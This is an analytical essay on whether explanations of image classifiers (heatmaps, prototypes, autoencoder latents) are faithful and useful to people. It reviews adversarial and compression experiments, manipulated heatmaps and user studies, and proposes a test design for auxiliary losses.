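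Measuring what a classifier relies on is safer than assuming it from how the images were made. If the beak and the wings are each enough to identify the species, a classifier might use only the beak. A faithful heatmap would then leave the wings unmarked, and a score based on marking both would wrongly penalise that heatmap.

Removing one part at a time can also mislead. If the classifier uses both the beak and the wings but needs only one of them, removing either alone won't change its prediction, and both will appear irrelevant unless someone removes them together. Results on drawings may not carry over to photographs, where parts overlap and backgrounds vary.

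### Similarity for a network and for a person

Prototype explanations also assume that images close together in the latent space look alike to people. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, reports that the image patches nearest to a prototype generally share one recognisable feature, such as the yellow stripe on a warbler's wing. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this still holds when the images change slightly. ProtoPNet's training includes a contrastive loss that pulls patches towards prototypes of their own class, so the results are directly relevant to what such a loss achieves.

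In one experiment, they took a correctly classified bird whose head matched a prototype of a head and searched for faint noise, at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, that would move the best match elsewhere, such as to the bird's stomach. They used only images that the network still classified correctly after the change. For each of 200 images, they tried this with the five most similar prototypes and counted a success if at least one best match moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

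Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used a change that occurs in practice, applying strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. With a ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% on test images compressed in the same way but 44.8% on the original ones. The network had evidently learned to use the traces of compression. Its explanations still displayed matching heads and wings, and nothing in them indicated that compression mattered. When they removed the compression from a test image, the similarity scores fell sharply and different prototypes ranked highest, although the two versions looked almost the same.

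The similarity scores in both experiments were faithful to what the network computed, as were the distances in Li and colleagues' digit network, but the user was wrong to read them as "these two look alike". Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are often useful, and they note that mistakes on birds are easy to spot. A doctor looking at a matched patch of tissue may not notice when the match is wrong.

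### Changing the explanation and keeping the answers

Hoffmann and colleagues altered the image, but altering the network can also change its explanations while leaving its predictions the same.

A linear classifier for MNIST shows how a gradient heatmap can change while the predictions stay the same. The corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in practically every digit image. If its weight is made 99 times as large as all the other weights combined, the scores for those images don't change, because the weight is multiplied by 0, but 99% of the gradient heatmap now lies on the corner. Real images leave many such directions in pixel space unused, and a network's gradient can take almost any value along them.

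Christopher Anders and colleagues used this freedom in 2020 to construct classifiers that behave the same on real data but have manipulated heatmaps. Juyeon Heo and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2019 by fine-tuning ImageNet classifiers with an extra loss on the heatmap. This moved the highlighted regions to places they chose and reduced accuracy only slightly.

Heo and colleagues' extra loss has the same form as the losses meant to improve heatmaps, but a different target. If training can move a heatmap to an irrelevant place without changing the predictions, it can also move one onto the bird without changing them. The classifier would then still rely on the lake.

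Some losses train the quantity later used as the score. The supervised contrastive loss does this with cluster scores, and a heatmap loss does it with the share of the heatmap on the object. Such a score may be a reasonable sign of faithfulness before training, but training favours whatever raises it most easily, which may or may not be a change in how the classifier decides.

Nauta and colleagues consider including measures of explanation quality in training the most promising research direction. This may well produce better explanations, but a measure used in training can no longer serve as evidence that the explanations improved. In the MNIST example, a different measure, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, reveals the trick because it gives the corner an importance of zero.

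### An autoencoder with one number for each digit

An autoencoder published as an online demo is a harder case. It reduces each MNIST image to ten numbers, one for each digit, and visitors can draw digits by moving ten sliders. The developer used a method called gradient routing to assign each number to a digit, without adding a term to the loss. When the network trains on a 7, the decoder receives all ten numbers, but the gradient returns to the encoder only through the number reserved for 7. That number is therefore trained only on 7s.

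The largest of the ten numbers matched the correct digit for 92.58% of images. The reconstructions were rather poor, and the developer trained the model several times to get one that worked well enough to display.

A commenter objected that this was close to tautological, because the developer had used the labels to decide where the error signal could go, so finding the labels in the latent space revealed nothing new. The commenter compared the result to training ten autoencoders, one per digit, and joining them together. The developer replied that the loss contained no reference to the labels, that it was not obvious beforehand that blocking gradients would be enough, and that the encoder presumably shares some computation between digits. The commenter then withdrew the objection, saying they had probably misunderstood the method.

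The objection was partly right. The labels determined which images trained which number, and that is a form of supervision whether or not it appears in the loss. The match between numbers and digits is therefore not a discovery about handwriting or evidence that autoencoders naturally organise themselves this way.

Calling the result "tautological" goes too far, though, because it could have failed and partly did. The encoder receives no label when it processes a new image, so it must recognise the digit to make the right number the largest, and it failed for about 7% of images. In some training runs, the network also represented a digit with negative values until the developer restricted the numbers to positive ones.

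The developer imposed an interpretation and then showed that the network largely conformed to it. This can be useful, just as it is useful to label the switches in a fuse box and wire them to match. Showing more than conformity would require a test that the training did not build in. For example, one could check whether a digit that is ambiguous between a 4 and a 9 raises both numbers, and whether their sizes predict which mistakes the model makes. One could also check whether raising the number for 7 changes only how much the drawing looks like a 7. Because there are only ten numbers for the whole image, each probably also carries information about slant and thickness, which its label does not cover.

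### What people do with explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to test whether explanations help people judge a classifier. They compared Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet with BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image regions, and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Most studies used photographs of birds, and the main ones hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

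In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For two of the methods, they also chose the species that they thought the model had predicted:

| Bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
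|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the prediction when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted the prediction when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct species when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct species when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Chose the model's answer when the model was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

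Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. When the model was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM identified its answer about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct species. The heatmaps thus conveyed something about the model's prediction, but not that it was wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can have this effect, so the low score for choosing the correct species doesn't show that the heatmaps were unfaithful.

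Kim and colleagues compared participants' answers with three automatic scores for how well the Grad-CAM heatmaps located the bird or object, and found that the scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence. They also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matched part of the image. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's own similarity scores was 0.06. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' argument, even though Kim and colleagues used no specially designed noise.

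*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and that it hides the similarity scores and sorts the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations considerably because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. The objection limits what the study shows about ProtoPNet and ProtoTree as designed, but it doesn't support showing the full explanations to ordinary users.

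Two studies from 2026 measure more directly whether people can predict a model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how correct the explanations were. They used artificial curves instead of photographs, since people can often guess an image classifier's answer by recognising the object. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random bumps, and a heatmap marked where it was. For some groups they shifted the heatmap so that it only partly overlapped the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 participants predicted the answers of a simulated classifier for 20 new curves:

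| Overlap of the heatmap with the true cause | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People understood less when the heatmaps were less correct, but the difference between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, and below 70% understanding was already too low to fall much further. Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some participants, while others stayed near chance. Some people predicted well while describing the wrong pattern, so good predictions don't prove that someone has understood the rule.

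These percentages don't translate into pixel-flipping scores, and the study used no images or real classifier. It still gives a reason to doubt that a small gain in measured faithfulness will make any difference to users.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study with 33 people on bird photographs. Participants predicted the model's decision correctly in 51.5% of cases with the new part-based explanations, 46.5% with ProtoViT, 38.4% with Grad-CAM and 33.3% with PDiscoFormer. If there were 99 answers per method, which is consistent with these percentages, the lead over ProtoViT is five answers. They report only one significant difference, between the new explanations and PDiscoFormer.

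### Interpretability scores and usefulness

People who use an explanation may want to change a model as well as predict it. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable sparse autoencoders are also more useful for changing a model. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, not image classifiers, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

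Wang and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model describe each unit and then use that description to predict which new texts would activate the unit. To score usefulness, they strengthened a unit while the model containing it was writing. Another language model then judged whether the text expressed the unit's concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so in a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one is also the more useful one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active units.

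Wang and colleagues then selected the units that most affected the model's confidence in its next word, and report that the correlation vanished (−0.07). But this second correlation is between interpretability and the percentage improvement each autoencoder gained from the selection, not its usefulness afterwards. An autoencoder that was already useful has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't support the paper's suggestion that interpretability is irrelevant among the most effective units.

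The weak correlation of 0.30 is the sounder finding. Whether it holds for image classifiers is unknown, but Sharma's aircraft classifier suggests that it does. Its units had recognisable meanings, yet switching one off never changed a prediction.

### A test for an auxiliary loss

A convincing test would begin with two classifiers that differ only in the auxiliary loss. Using the same architecture, augmentation and training length for both, with at least five runs each, would remove the confounds in Arrighi and colleagues' comparison. If the loss changes accuracy, the researchers could train networks of several sizes with and without it and compare equally accurate pairs. Photographs of birds with separately stored backgrounds would suit this test because the researchers could swap a lake for a forest.

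To test whether the gain is real, researchers would choose, before training, a measure of faithfulness that the loss does not optimise. For a loss on Grad-CAM heatmaps, this could be the effect of removing whole parts of the bird, replacing them in several ways and comparing the results with removal in random order. For a contrastive loss, it could be the same measure, but not a silhouette score.

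Next, they would intervene on the latent space. Encoding each of several hundred birds over a lake and again over a forest gives pairs of latent vectors, and the average difference between the two, scaled to length 1, is a background direction v. For a new photograph with latent vector z, they would set the position along v to its average value μ and leave everything else unchanged. With a linear classification layer, a class's score then changes by

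(μ − z·v)(w·v)

where w is the class's weight vector. The researchers would compare this change, photograph by photograph, with the importance that the explanation gives to the background. They would also compare it with the effect of actually swapping the background, in case the direction captures only part of it, and repeat the calculation with random directions. If the auxiliary loss makes explanations more faithful, the agreement should be closer in the network trained with it.

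Finally, people would predict the classifier's answers, including its errors. Errors are essential because participants could usually predict the answers of a classifier that is right 90% of the time by naming the bird and ignoring the explanation. If the classifier was wrong on half of the chosen photographs, this would work only half the time. Participants would practise with feedback and then predict answers for new photographs without feedback. Using language models instead of people would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations.

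The study should have four groups, one with and one without explanations for each classifier, because one classifier's errors may be easier to guess even without explanations. It should test whether explanations help more for the classifier trained with the auxiliary loss. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points between two groups. Comparing two differences doubles the variance, so the same precision requires about 100 people per group, or 400 in all. At the £3 that Baer and colleagues paid each participant, this would cost £1,200. Kim and colleagues, who spent $70 on one of their studies, found that the main obstacles were the time and expertise needed to design the study and its interface.
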